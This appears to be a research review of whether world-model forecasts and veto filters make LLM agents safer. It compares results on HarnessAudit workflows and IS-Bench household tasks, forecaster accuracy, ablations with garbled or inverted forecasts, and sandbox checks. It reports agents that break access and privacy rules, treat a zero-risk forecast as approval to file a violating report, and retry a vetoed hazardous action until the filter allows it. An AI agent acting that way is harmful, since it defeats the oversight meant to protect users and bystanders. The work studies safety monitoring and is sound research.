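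The same language model was usually both the agent and the forecaster. The forecasts followed SafePred's method, so no fixed policy took over after the proposed action.

One of the two test environments, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with limits on which tools and files an agent may use and who may receive information. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation. The completion score, also out of 100, gives partial credit.

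| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, advice | Safety, veto | Completion, no forecast | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The veto raised the safety score of all four agents. Qwen gained 8.3 points with little loss of useful work, while GLM gained 10.1 points but its completion score fell by 8.4. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be partly chance, since Qwen's score varied even without forecasts. Zhao and colleagues report three such scores, one for each forecaster they paired with Qwen, and they range from 76.8 to 78.8.

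Advice lowered Qwen's safety score in all three comparisons, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. The veto helped Qwen less when another model made the forecasts, with gains of 2.7 points using Gemini and 3.7 using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks with hazards such as water near a power strip. The veto raised the share of runs that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33%, lowered GLM's from 28% to 21%, and hardly changed the other two models' shares. GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22% in the advice condition even though it never asked for advice, so a difference of five or six points can arise without any forecast. This makes GLM's 7-point loss uncertain, but Gemini's 13-point gain is still fairly convincing.

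The veto used about 850,000 tokens per workflow task, 6.3 times as many as the agent used without forecasts, and about 141,000 per household task, 3.2 times as many. Much of the total came from resending the rules and the history of the run to the forecaster for each check.

### Good forecasts that agents do not use well

In the workflows, agents asked for advice in 25 to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe never exceeded 20%. Bad forecasts could explain this, but agents may also fail to benefit from good ones.

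Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested that possibility by letting agents try moves in an exact copy of their environment before acting, so the predictions were always right. Nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing the box-pushing game Sokoban.

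With the simulator available, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, rose by one or two percentage points for two, and stayed the same for one. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every run, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of runs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate actions before taking them, average performance fell further on every task.

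The usual problem was that agents kept replanning or repeated the same actions after a simulation. Runs with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, though harder cases probably prompt more calls. Exceptions included GPT-5, whose success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%.

This experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and measured success, not safety. But Zhao and colleagues also found that optional advice helped inconsistently with newer models, so the problem has not disappeared.

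One reason may be that agents use a forecast to confirm what they have already decided. In a run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast before filing it. The forecaster found no private data in the report and put the risk at zero. The agent took this as approval and filed the report, but the audit recorded a violation of a rule about access to related cases. Qian and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when models answered questions about images, and they suggest having agents simulate and compare several alternatives.

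### How far ahead the forecasts can be trusted

An agent can ignore advice but not a veto, so the accuracy of a forecast matters more when it is used to veto actions. Zhao and colleagues measured this accuracy by having seven models predict whether a particular action in a recorded run would break a safety rule. In the workflows, that action was the one just proposed or any of the next five. In the household tasks, it was the one just proposed or either of the next two.

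The forecasters often had high overall accuracy even though they missed many violations. This can happen when violations are rare. If 10 of 100 actions break a rule, a forecaster that flags three of those 10 and raises no false alarms is right 93% of the time but misses 70% of the violations.

Several models caught a much smaller share of violations after the first action, even where their accuracy held steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, caught a fairly stable share when it predicted the later action directly, and some models recovered at the third household action. Forecasters also tended to miss more household violations when they had only general safety advice, or rules from other tasks, instead of the rules for the task at hand.

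The test was strict in two ways. A forecaster that expected a leak one step too late was counted wrong on both steps, although its warning would have been useful. The forecaster also had to guess what the agent would do next. A filter with a fallback policy doesn't have to guess, because it chooses the later actions itself, so these results may understate how well such a filter could look ahead. The results also do not cover harm that comes after the last simulated step.

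#### When a text-based world model is accurate

Predicting violations requires some ability to predict how the environment will respond. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more basic ability in five text-based environments. They trained small open models on tens of thousands of recorded runs and compared them with larger models that had seen at most three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's actual response.

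The last column of the table covers longer simulations, in which agents worked entirely inside the trained world model. Li and colleagues then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The column gives the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Replay success relative to real |
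|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

The exact-match rule lowers some of these figures because it rejects correct predictions that use different words. Even so, training made a large difference, and predictions were clearly better for the simulated kitchen, which has a limited number of objects that follow fixed rules, than for the shop, whose search engine can return almost anything. The world model could not guess the search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real ones, the replay figure for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

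The world model was also less accurate for agents unlike the one in its training data. It was trained on runs by GPT-4o, and its replay figure in the shop was only 0.16 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In the science environment, training on runs by four agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's figure from 0.49 to 0.81. This matters for safety because an agent that misbehaves may do things that are rare in the training data, and accurate forecasts are most important in those cases.

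### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

Zhao and colleagues next kept the veto but changed the information it supplied. They tested this in the digital workflows with Qwen, GLM and Gemini.

Four of the alterations changed what the agent could read. The researchers removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated sentences about folders and documents, garbled its key words, or substituted filler of about the same length. In a fifth test, they inverted the forecast, so the filter allowed actions it had judged risky and blocked those it had judged safe.

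With the unrelated sentences, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score dropped from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains need not come from the agent using the forecast properly.

That is right, but it doesn't show that the forecast was unnecessary. In all four tests, the filter kept the original judgment of whether the action was risky, so it could still veto the actions that the forecaster had rated dangerous. Qwen lost the explanation, and an agent told only that something is wrong will have more trouble finding an acceptable alternative. Three of the alterations also removed the numerical risk score, which may have changed how strictly the filter applied its judgment.

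SafePred's own tests fit this reading. When Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's advice about predicted risk, the agent still followed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks but completed 7 of them instead of about 11.

GLM also became safer and less productive when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled, but Gemini became both less safe and less productive. The content of the explanation therefore seems to have improved Gemini's safety as well as its productivity.

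#### High safety scores from doing very little

The table gives the results of inverting the forecast. It also includes a test in which the filter ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, a *sandbox*, and checked the actual result against the safety rules.

| Version of the veto | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
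|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

All three agents got their best safety scores in this table with a filter whose judgments were deliberately inverted. Most proposed actions are presumably harmless, so an inverted filter blocks most of the work. A high safety score can therefore come from blocking actions rather than predicting harm, as it would with a guard that stops every run.

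This doesn't mean that the normal veto also worked by obstruction. Qwen's completion score fell by only 1.2 points under the normal veto, compared with about 70 under the inverted one. Obstruction more plausibly explains part of GLM's gain, which came with a larger loss of useful work.

Some of the improvement could still come from the interruption itself, because an agent that has to stop and reconsider may become more careful, whatever the reason for the veto. Researchers could test this by vetoing actions at random, at the same rate as the filter. The inverted forecast can't replace this test because it blocks far more actions and selects the wrong ones.

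#### Checking the real result

For Qwen and GLM, the sandbox did no better than the ordinary forecast, and violations continued later in the runs. The sandbox should have helped a great deal if wrong forecasts were the main problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that accurate information about one action doesn't guarantee a safe run, because the agent may not take it into account in later decisions.

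Another possible reason is that the sandbox showed only the immediate result of a single action, so it could miss damage that depends on later steps. It also applied only the safety checks available for that step, and the final audit may have counted violations that those checks did not cover. The results don't separate these explanations.

Gemini, by contrast, had a safety score of 82.4 with the sandbox, about 10 points higher than with the normal forecast and 13 points higher than with no forecast. Its completion score also rose slightly. This is the study's best evidence that accurate information about consequences can make an agent safer without making it worse at its tasks.

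A correct warning may not prevent an unsafe action if the agent can't carry out the recommended precaution. In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The filter blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The forecaster predicted the same hazard but now rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the filter allowed the action. The run failed its safety check. Simulating the precaution before recommending it would have shown that it was impossible.

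### Evidence that forecasts can help

In their live tests, Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose language models that they had not trained to forecast. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this lack of training is a serious handicap. Zhao and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence against the idea that adding any forecast makes an agent safer, but weaker evidence about filters with specially trained predictors.

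The designers of two such filters removed the predictive parts and measured the effect. Without its written forecast, the guard built by Xiong and colleagues missed more attacks, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, 56% instead of 68%. If the forecast had worked mainly by making the guard stricter, the agent should have completed more tasks without it. Xiong and colleagues also made a stricter version of the guard by changing how they rewarded forecasts during training. This version cut the average rate of successful attacks to 3.4%, less than half the standard guard's rate, but the agent completed only 46% of harmless tasks.

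Lin and colleagues found something similar when they removed the network that DreamGuard uses to track a run and predict its next state. On one benchmark, the remaining filter caught every dangerous run but also raised an alarm in 74% of the safe ones, compared with 10% for the full system. In both filters, an important benefit of the predictive part was preventing unnecessary interventions.

Li and colleagues also tried a veto on a single irreversible action, checkout in the online shop. Checking out ends the episode, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Before each checkout, the trained world model predicted whether the purchase would succeed, and the agent went ahead only if the model predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping, up to a fixed number of checks.

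All seven agents succeeded more often with this veto than without it. With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%, GPT-5's from 51% to 54%, and GPT-4o's from 29% to 34%. Agents often did worse when allowed 50 checks than when allowed fewer, possibly because repeated checks changed their behavior in ways the world model had not learned to predict.

Checkout suits this kind of filter well because it is easy to recognize, it can't be undone, and the world model was trained on 70,000 recorded shopping runs. But the veto also gave the agents more time to look for the right product, which could explain part of the improvement. A comparison with agents that had to delay checkout for the same number of steps, without any forecast, would show how much the extra time contributed.
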